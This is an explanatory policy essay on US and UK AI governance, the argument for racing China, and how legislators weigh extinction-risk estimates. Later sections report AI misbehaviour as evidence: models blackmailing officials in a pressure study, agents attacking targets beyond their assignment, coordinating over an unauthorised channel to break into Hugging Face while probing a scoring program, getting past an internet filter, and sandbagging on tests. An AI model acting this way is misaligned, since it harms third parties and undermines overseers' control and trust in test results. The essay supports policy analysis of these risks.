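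In July 2025 the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* under the heading "Winning the Race". In it, Trump called it "a national security imperative" for the United States to achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance (quoted in Ernest Chiang's notes on the plan). GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* lists the means as faster private innovation, more infrastructure, and American leadership in AI policy and security. National security in this account means being ahead, a goal with no obvious stopping point because a lead can always be longer. A country can also be well ahead and still lose control of the AI it has built.

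Congress showed more interest in what might go wrong. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff share the chair, and the other members, whom DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) also counts among the "top brass", include the deputy heads of the armed services. The provision, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), requires the committee to write a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The committee must also forecast how such systems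 might come about, find out whether adversaries are pursuing them, and develop ways to defend against them.

One clause requires the committee to assess how humans could override AI "through technical, policy, or other operational controls". Congress was thinking of commanders and the Pentagon's own systems, and the section gives nobody power over private laboratories. But the deputy secretary must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part, so the new Congress should have an official military view of AGI within weeks of taking office.

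Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is mainly about hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order uses a classified threshold for "advanced cyber capabilities" to determine which models are "covered frontier models", so a model that resisted shutdown but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

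Under Trump's AI executive order, developers of covered models may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the models to other trusted partners. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had set 90 days. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Congress could still create such a requirement.

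Another section directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". This suits cases such as a criminal using an AI agent to hack a bank, but it is a poor fit for the Hugging Face break-in because no person appears to have intended that attack.

By September the administration had a framework for the voluntary reviews but was keeping it confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, sent Trump a coalition letter on 9 September asking him to publish the framework.

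On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court could enforce it. On 4 October, he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. Choosing an intelligence chief fits the view of AI as a contest between states.

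The names of the accord and the force are misleading because Trump dislikes the term "AI" and says "super intelligence" instead, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both therefore concern AI in general, rather than American policy on superintelligence in the sense used by the ban bills.

### Protecting models from theft

A country gains little from building AI first if a rival can copy the result. The most valuable thing to steal is a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. A thief with the weights can run the model without paying to train it and can usually remove its safeguards.

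The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a House bill of June 2025, would require the National Security Agency (NSA) to write an "AI Security Playbook" against theft of advanced AI. The bill's text, in AGORA's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), covers AI that would pose "a grave national security threat" in the wrong hands, such as systems that match or exceed human experts in biological weapons, hacking, persuasion or self-improvement. The NSA would look for weak points in data centres and laboratories and identify the information that would help a thief most. The bill includes in that information both model weights and "core insights" about how to train and engineer such systems.

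The NSA would also have to identify in the playbook what level of security, if any, would require "substantial involvement" by the government in developing or overseeing the most advanced systems. It would have to describe a hypothetical project to build them in "a highly secure governmental environment", with staff vetting, access controls and measures against espionage. The NSA would in effect be outlining the commission's Manhattan Project without starting it. Under the bill, the request to identify security levels does not authorise any regulation.

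Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill. ExecutiveGov reports that their version would have the NSA consult the national laboratories and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. It allows 180 days for the first report and another year for the second, while the House bill sets deadlines of 90 and 270 days after enactment.

Congress has enacted a smaller measure. Section 6601 of the 2026 defence act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), requires the NSA to develop guidance to protect advanced AI from "theft or sabotage by nation-state adversaries". Companies need not follow the guidance, and the NSA's director decides how much of it to classify. The NSA's AI Security Center, which must develop it, had gained its own basis in statute only a year earlier, according to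 Lawfare. The section omits the hypothetical government project and the question of when the state should step in. The guidance may be what survived of an "AI security playbook" listed in the contents of a House intelligence bill published by the U.S. Congress. The fuller Readiness Act was still a proposal in January 2026, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends.

### The year-end defence bill

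On 4 December 2026 the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 was nearly finished, but negotiators had not released the final text. The House had passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that a week earlier Senate Democrats had refused to begin debate because of Trump's military actions involving Iran and the size of the budget. The House version would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Defense Department.

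The main AI provisions are about chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed, agreed on 3 December to include three measures.

- The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and its competitors selling China chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line, and would try to stop Chinese companies using such chips remotely in foreign data centres. Eastland gives the length of the sales ban as at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues described a revised draft with a permanent ban.
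- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require some means of tracking advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would tighten controls on the machines that make chips. American officials would first negotiate with allies and then apply the rules to foreign companies anyway. After a late change, companies such as the Dutch firm ASML would need permission to service restricted machines in China, where an earlier draft forbade it.

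A year earlier Nvidia had successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure. Congress has since turned against the company. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measures will probably become law.

The Commerce Department had approved the sale of almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe, although none had shipped by then. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* explains that the Overwatch Act would treat chip sales more like arms sales and let Congress block licences. That would make it harder for a president to trade away export controls in a negotiation with Beijing.

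Opponents think the measures could backfire. Huang argues that shutting Nvidia out of China gives its competitor Huawei a protected home market in which to improve. In July Beijing called the chip curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Congress is also working on its yearly intelligence bill. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee (2026) said the committee's version has "a particularly strong focus on the global AI race". According to Senator Warner's office (2026), the Senate version would create opportunities to test AI models before companies deploy them.

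### "If we stop, China will not"

The most common objection to a ban is that China would carry on building. Several claims lie behind it.

1. China can build superintelligence, or soon will be able to.
2. It would keep going if the United States stopped.
3. Whoever builds superintelligence first will gain a decisive advantage.
4. The United States would keep control of the system it built.
5. No agreement could reliably stop both countries.

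If all five claims are true, the United States should build as fast as it can. The objection to a ban is strongest when one country stops alone. The ban bills therefore require the government to seek a treaty, but a domestic ban could take effect long before other countries agreed to a treaty.

The claim that China is close behind the United States is plausible. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The claim that China would keep going if the United States stopped is harder to judge, because nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows what it would do. Chinese companies would have strong commercial reasons to continue. But they learn from American models and research, and following a leader is cheaper than developing the technology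 alone, so they might slow down if the United States stopped.

Export controls weaken the case for racing if they work, a difficulty their supporters seldom discuss. If China cannot easily overtake the United States, the United States has more time to spend on safety. If the controls fail, the case for racing is stronger, but there is less reason to keep the controls. Supporters can still defend both policies, for instance by arguing that controls only delay China by a year or two. But an official who says that the chip bills will hold China back, and also that America cannot take three months for testing, needs to explain why China's delay would be too short to allow that testing.

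People usually defend the third claim by saying that superintelligence would improve itself, so a lead of a few months would soon be too large to close. If progress is more gradual, the second country would get there a little later, and the first country's advantage may be no greater than that from other military technologies. A system that improves itself quickly is also the hardest kind to supervise, so this defense of the third claim is a reason to be less confident of the fourth.

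The usual reply to the fourth claim is that an uncontrolled system endangers its builder too. A superintelligence that escaped from a laboratory in California would threaten the United States at least as much as one that escaped in Beijing. This is right, but an official might still accept some risk of losing control in order to reduce the risk of a Chinese victory.

An example with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a hurried developer has a 20% chance of losing control of its system and a careful one has a 5% chance, and the United States has a 90% chance of finishing first if both countries move at the same pace but a 60% chance if it slows down alone.

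| | American system first, under control | Chinese system first, under control | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 72% | 8% | 20% |
| The United States slows down alone | 57% | 32% | 11% |
| Both slow down | 85.5% | 9.5% | 5% |

If the United States slows down alone, the chance of losing control falls by nine percentage points, but the chance of a Chinese victory rises by 24. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if losing control would be nearly three times as bad for the United States as a Chinese victory. Someone who expects loss of control to mean extinction will think it far worse than that, while someone who expects engineers to contain the system after a week of damage will prefer to race. If both countries slow down, the risk of losing control falls by three quarters and China's chances barely change, so almost everyone should prefer this to a race. Slowing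 down helps only if careful developers lose control less often than hasty ones.

Much therefore depends on the fifth claim. An agreement would be easier to verify than many people assume, at least for now. Training the largest models takes many thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make, and enough electricity to supply a town. Inspectors could count the chips and visit the sites that use them.

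The Chip Security Act would require much of the same technology. The industry had argued that chip tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible, but Eastland reports that Nvidia has announced that some foreign customers must install software that can locate its processors for American government audits. China would be unlikely to trust software that reports to the American government, but engineers could presumably build a version that reports to both governments.

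But knowing where a chip is does not reveal what it is computing, and better methods may let developers train dangerous systems with fewer chips. Arms control has both succeeded and failed in the past. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and then ran a large secret biological weapons programme. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union stationed inspectors outside each other's missile plants and destroyed the weapons it covered. That treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. A treaty on superintelligence would need inspections at least as intrusive as those under the 1987 treaty, in laboratories that both governments regard as strategic assets.

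Rivals might also restrain each other without trust. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued that if a country came close to building superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it would either dominate them or lose control of the AI. The rivals would try to stop it, first by spying and hacking into its training runs and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. Since every government could foresee this, none would openly race to build superintelligence. The paper called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It opposed a Manhattan Project for AI because rivals would notice it and respond.

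Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND questioned the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas this theory has countries attacking a rival that has not attacked anyone. They would need to know how close the rival was to building advanced AI, which is much harder to detect than a missile launch, and their sabotage would have to succeed against models that a company can copy to several sites. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could also start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest precautions such as building data centres away from cities and making the steps of escalation clear in advance. The theory may describe how frightened governments would behave, but it is a poor substitute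 for an agreement, and it would make a false alarm very dangerous.

The China objection is weaker in Britain, because a British ban would have little effect on who wins a race between two much larger countries. For the same reason, a British ban would do little by itself to prevent superintelligence, so its value would lie mostly in the example it set and any treaty it helped bring about.

### The US-China dialogue

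After Trump's summit with President Xi Jinping in late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two sides were to meet by November. The White House called the arrangement the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews. The two statements otherwise match closely, and neither contains a promise to limit what either country builds.

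VOA asked several specialists how the incident channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks, and said news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

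Triolo also said that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. A president cannot warn Beijing about an accident that a company has not reported. The accord and the executive order are voluntary, so the channel gives Congress a national security reason to enact the reporting requirements in bills such as the FRONTIER Act.

In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told a meeting on relations with China that the work had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He said the two countries were still establishing the incident channel. He also expected them to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. It is unclear whether they held the exchange planned for November. McGuire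 thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

The dialogue is a small counterexample to the claim that China will not cooperate. But Beijing gives up very little by taking part, and the dialogue is almost no evidence of whether China would accept inspectors in its data centres. The two governments are also discussing common dangers while Congress prepares to cut off China's supply of chips. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar during the Cold War, but Chinese officials may reasonably wonder whether an American proposal for a joint slowdown is a safety measure or another way to keep them behind.

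### Common measures and conflicts

People who fear China and people who fear losing control of AI can both support securing model weights. If Chinese spies stole the weights of a leading American model, the first group would see the United States lose its lead, and the second would see another developer gain a powerful system, perhaps with its safeguards removed, that no government could recall.

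The Readiness Act protects weights only from "threat actors", which it defines as nation states and "other highly resourced actors" capable of theft. That definition probably doesn't cover an AI system that copies itself out of a data centre. Some defences against spies, such as limits on how much data can leave a building, would also obstruct an escaping model, but others, such as security clearances for staff, would not. A legislator could fix this by adding a few words to the definition, and objections seem unlikely.

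Both groups can also want testing before release. The 30 days in Trump's order would give government scientists time to check whether a model evades supervision as well as whether it can hack a power company, but the order directs the benchmarks only at hacking. Chip tracking could help enforce export controls today and a treaty later. Export controls appeal to some people who fear superintelligence because they reduce the number of companies able to build it, but they also make China less willing to sign any agreement.

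Secrecy is harder to agree on, because people who fear theft want to keep research insights inside a few secure buildings, while people who fear loss of control want safety research to reach every developer, including Chinese ones. Safety research also overlaps with the research that others want to protect, since explaining how to test a model may reveal something about how to build it. Bessent's exchange of testing methods will run into this problem if it goes beyond generalities. A secret government project would make the problem worse, because the state would be building the technology as well as regulating it.

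The sharpest conflict is over what to do with a bad test result. The NSA might, for example, find that a new American model sometimes hides its actions from its supervisors, while intelligence agencies estimate that a Chinese laboratory is three months behind. An official who mainly fears loss of control would hold the model back until the fault was fixed, while one who mainly fears China would see a good reason to release it to the armed forces and fix it later. Executive Order 14409 leaves that decision to the company that built the model.

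## How legislators weigh uncertain evidence of extinction risk

AI has never wiped out a civilisation, so nobody can estimate the likelihood from past cases. Legislators have to rely on experts' estimates, warnings from people who run or have left AI companies, laboratory tests, and incidents in which AI agents took unauthorised actions. The estimates address extinction directly but are largely guesswork, and the incidents, though real, came nowhere near causing it.

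### Where "5% to 20%" comes from

In January 2026 Lord Strasburger told the House of Lords that expert reviews suggested a 5% to 20% probability of an existential catastrophe, and that "even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry". *A pause on superintelligent AI?*, by the blogger lovkush, reproduces the speech. Strasburger named no source for the range, but both ends resemble results from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley.

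*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the best documented of these surveys, conducted in October 2023. The survey team invited researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before and offered a $50 reward. Of the 18,459 researchers with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded. The team kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views about AI risk. Each participant saw only some of the questions, and three groups estimated the probability of slightly different versions of the same disaster.

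| What the researchers estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median answer to two of the questions is 5%, and the mean answer to the other is close to 20%. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very large numbers. If the range came from these figures, it does not mean that experts are confident the true figure lies between 5% and 20%. Speakers can also use the same survey to support a low number or a high one by choosing whether to quote a median or a mean.

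Strasburger also said that a majority of AI researchers in a 2022 survey had given at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The survey had 738 respondents, according to *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024). His claim is slightly wrong for the general question about the long-run effects of advanced AI, on which 48% of those who answered gave "extremely bad" outcomes a chance of 10% or more. By 2023 that share had fallen to 38%. The claim is roughly right for the question about control, on which the median was 10%, so at least half gave 10% or more, but only 162 people answered it.

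The three questions cover permanent disempowerment as well as human extinction, so none of these figures is an estimate of extinction alone. Two of the questions also set no deadline, so a minister planning for the next five years cannot tell how much of the risk falls within that period.

### What such numbers can show

The surveys show that worry about extinction is common among people who build AI. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, so a legislator can't reasonably dismiss the subject as the obsession of a few campaigners. But the surveys measure researchers' opinions, and there are good reasons to doubt that those opinions are accurate.

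One reason is in the table. The median estimate for extinction through loss of control was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is one form of the second and so cannot be more probable. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording seems to have affected the answers. Perhaps describing how the disaster would happen makes it easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were far lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

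The researchers' predictions about timing are unstable too. In 2023 they gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than a similar group had said 14 months before. But when asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2116. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their participants are experts in AI and have no known skill at forecasting. AI Impacts complains in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods. The sampling does seem careful for a survey of this kind, but better sampling would not make the respondents better forecasters.

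Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of an event at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the first question. Before the event began, the median answer was around 50%, ten times the researchers' median. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most. A parliamentary committee that hears mainly from witnesses who volunteer could also get an unrepresentative range of views.

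Individual experts disagree even more widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 10% to 20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and less than 0.01% from Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. It treats high estimates from knowledgeable people as grounds for taking the danger seriously. That seems fair, but LeCun is knowledgeable too, and his estimate is about ten thousand times lower than Yampolskiy's.

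*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Grace and colleagues also found that people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. Unfamiliarity may explain the low estimates, but people who think a danger is absurd rarely study it, so their opinion may instead explain their unfamiliarity. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a more useful division, between experts who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. A committee would probably learn more by asking a witness which view they hold, and what would change their mind, than by asking for a percentage.

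Experienced forecasters tend to give lower figures. In March 2026, users of the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about three percentage points. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord had estimated one in six, or about 17%, with AI accounting for about ten percentage points.

The estimates most useful to a legislator come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's estimates of the risk of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. The panel gave separate figures for a world where AI remains a capable assistant and one where, by 2030, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

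| Median expert's probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A catastrophe on this scale would kill about 800 million people, which is far short of extinction. The estimates are nonetheless better suited to policy because they have deadlines and make the main assumption explicit, but they are still opinions about something that has never happened. The panel also answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

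### Warnings from insiders

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 AI experts and public figures signed it. The statement does not estimate the probability of extinction or describe how it might happen, which made it easy for people with different views to sign. A legislator can cite it as evidence of broad concern, but not of agreement about a remedy.

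Congress reacted more strongly to one researcher than it had to hundreds of signatures. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that it and its competitors were building systems they would not be able to control. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes a rush of proposals from both parties that week. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, said that most politicians were hearing from an AI researcher for the first time.

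Critics soon questioned Coxon's motives. Senator Ted Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts asking whether he had coordinated with non-profits that support liberal causes and have ties to Anthropic staff. Taylor Budowich, who runs an advocacy group supporting Trump's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". Coxon said he had decided to leave on his own. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company vested, which suggests that going public cost him money.

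Suspicion of a witness's motives is more reasonable when the witness runs an AI company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the risk at 10% to 25%. A warning that a product might end the world also implies that it is very powerful, and a large company can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small competitor. But companies that play down the danger also have an interest. They have spent millions of dollars on lobbying and advertising. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and others have welcomed oversight in public while sometimes warning against particular measures in private.

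If legislators ignored every witness with an interest in the outcome, they would hear from almost nobody who has seen a frontier model before release. They can instead separate what witnesses have seen from what they predict. If a former employee says that a company ignored a failed safety test, a committee can ask for the test results and question other staff. It has no comparable way to check a prediction of extinction, so the witness's motives matter more in that case.

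The US State Department commissioned *Defense in Depth* (2024) from Gladstone AI, a small American company. Gladstone's researchers interviewed more than 200 people in government and industry. They warned that advanced AI could, in the worst case, threaten human extinction, and recommended making it illegal to train models above a set amount of computing power. Newspapers often described the report as a government finding, but it carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the government's views.

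Gladstone AI also reported that someone at a leading laboratory had informally asked colleagues how likely it was that an AI incident would have global and irreversible effects during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. No such incident occurred, but this is only weak evidence that the estimates were too high, since even the highest implied an 80% chance of no incident. Several more years of similar predictions would make it much easier to judge whether insiders exaggerate the risk, so committees should ask for predictions with dates.

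### Laboratory tests

Tests have an advantage over opinions because other people can repeat them. The House of Lords Library describes a 2025 study in which researchers gave AI models harmless business goals in an imaginary company and then put them under pressure. Some models blackmailed officials, leaked sensitive information or disobeyed orders.

Politicians can easily make such results sound more alarming than they are. In the January debate, the Bishop of Hereford said that early examples of "super AI" had threatened to blackmail their programmers when facing shutdown. He was probably thinking of this study or a similar one. Nobody had built a superintelligence, however, and the researchers had designed the situation to provoke bad behaviour. The study shows that models can behave this way, but not how often they would do so in an ordinary office.

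The AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks whether models are gaining the abilities they would need to escape control. In December 2025 it reported that some of these abilities were improving. According to the Library, experts still agreed at that time that existing systems could not undermine human control.

By September 2026 AISI had more worrying results, The Next Web reported, from testing an early version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, with the company's cyber safeguards turned off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. Unlike a survey of opinions, these results show a specific dangerous behaviour becoming more common from one model to another under similar conditions, but they don't translate into a probability of catastrophe.

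A reassuring test result is harder to interpret than an alarming one. A model might deliberately perform badly to hide what it can do, which researchers call "sandbagging", or it might behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Legislators should therefore give more weight to alarming results.

### The break-ins of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software for other developers, lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents, which it was testing for hacking ability, had probably carried it out.

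METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

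Similar failures occurred in other tests and at other developers. Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July that three Anthropic models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. One of them, Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites during the summer.

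Together these incidents are strong evidence about control, because the failures occurred at more than one company and in more than one test. The Hugging Face attack also shows that agents can coordinate in large numbers, and that a developer may take a week to learn what its own systems have done. A company that says its tests are secure should now have to demonstrate it.

METR's findings are weak evidence about extinction risk. The AI agents involved were apparently trying to understand a scoring program, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it knew what had happened. To endanger humanity, agents would have to withstand governments' attempts to stop them and find a way to kill people or take power from them on an enormous scale. Nothing in the findings suggests these agents were close to doing either.

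In the earlier invented example, even odds at each of three steps gave a one in eight chance that a superintelligence would disable a state. If the break-ins made someone certain that companies would lose control of it, that chance would double to one in four, but the other two steps would be as uncertain as before. This substantial increase would justify changes to policy, but most of the doubt about extinction lies elsewhere.

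### How Britain ranks rare disasters

Britain's main list of possible disasters is the National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. Ministers published the current edition, UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in.

The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how officials compare 95 entries as different as floods and terrorist attacks. For each entry, they write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then estimate the chance that this scenario will occur at least once in the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, or the next two years for malicious threats, because those change faster. They place each estimate in one of five bands.

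| Likelihood score | Chance within the period |
|---|---|
| 5 | More than 25% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 1 | Less than 0.2% |

Officials also score impact from 1 to 5, based on deaths, economic damage, disruption to essential services and other harms. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen has an impact score of 5 and a likelihood score of 4, which makes it one of the most serious risks in the register.

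The UK government gives AI no scores because it classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem that gradually weakens the country. Its *National Risk Register* (2025) explains that ordinary probability estimates work less well for such risks. Its *Chronic risks analysis* covers 26 of them. In February 2026 a minister said that loss-of-control scenarios were in the technology department's AI risk register (Parallel Parliament).

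The chronic category suits the passive form of loss of control, in which people slowly stop supervising AI, but it fits the active form poorly. An attack on the payments system by hundreds of agents one weekend would be a sudden event requiring an emergency response, which is how the government defines an acute risk. There is a good case for giving such a scenario its own entry, with a likelihood estimate and a response plan, whatever ministers think about the risk of extinction.

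### Putting a number in the register

Suppose an expert tells a committee that the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next ten years is 10%. To compare this with the risks in the register, the committee has to convert it to a five-year figure. The simplest way is to assume that the danger is the same every year (a constant hazard). The chance of getting through ten years safely is 90%, so the chance of getting through five is the square root of 0.9, or about 94.9%. That leaves about a 5.1% chance of catastrophe. The same method turns 1% over ten years into about 0.5% over five.

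| Chance over ten years | As an accident (five years) | Score | As a malicious threat (two years) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1% | 4 | 2.1% | 3 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 2 | 0.2% | 2, barely |

If an AI catastrophe had a 10% chance of happening over ten years, it would rank alongside a pandemic. Even at 1%, it would score 2, higher than some risks the government already plans for.

The example also shows two problems with using the register this way. An expert who said 9.7% instead of 10% would put the risk in band 3, although nobody can estimate it that precisely. The score also depends on whether officials classify an uncontrolled system as an accident or a malicious threat, which is also what divides people over whether AI can be an enemy.

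The assumption of a constant hazard is probably wrong too, since superintelligence does not exist yet. If the whole 10% risk fell in the second half of the decade, the five-year figure would be close to zero, and the risk would look negligible until little time was left to pass a law. The forecasters' figures for 2030 partly avoid this problem because they cover about five years. Their estimate is 0.08% if progress is slow, which falls in the lowest band, and 1% if it is rapid, which is on the border between bands 2 and 3.

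The impact score has a different problem, because the 2025 edition gave its top fatality score of 5 to any event that killed more than 1,000 people. An explosion that killed 1,500 people would therefore score the same as human extinction. Each step on the scale is about five times as large as the one before, so if officials extended it, the death of everyone in Britain would score 11. They have little reason to extend it, because the register is meant to help hospitals, councils and businesses prepare, and stockpiling supplies would not help if everyone died. The reasonable worst case might also exclude extinction as a highly unlikely extreme. The register can help a legislator judge an AI disaster that the country would survive, but it was not designed to assess existential risk.

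### The American assessment

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 as part of that year's defence bill. The Act defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. It requires the homeland security secretary and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess such risks, report to Congress and repeat the report every ten years. The report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years.

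The choice of 30 years matters because, if the hazard is constant, a 5.1% probability over Britain's five years becomes about 27% over 30. An American official and a British one who agreed completely about the danger could therefore give their legislatures very different probabilities for the same threat.

RAND's 2024 *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI. Geologists and astronomers can estimate how often large eruptions and impacts occur because both leave traces over millions of years. AI has no such history, and RAND's researchers were much less certain about it. They considered the danger AI might pose by itself and how it might worsen other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics. They concluded that overall global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep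 rising over the next decade.

The Act also requires the government to plan how it would protect and supply the population after a catastrophe. It does not give anyone the power to inspect or stop an AI developer. Congress has in effect decided that extinction is plausible enough to study and prepare for, but not whether the risk justifies regulation.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

A witness might concede that the chance of extinction is one in a million, but add that eight billion people would die. Multiplying the two gives 8,000 expected deaths, about five times the number who die on Britain's roads in a year. If the witness also counts everybody who might have been born over the next million years, the expected loss is larger than that from any other problem a parliament deals with. Critics object that this reasoning can justify almost any power, because anyone can invent a disaster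 with enough victims to outweigh its low probability.

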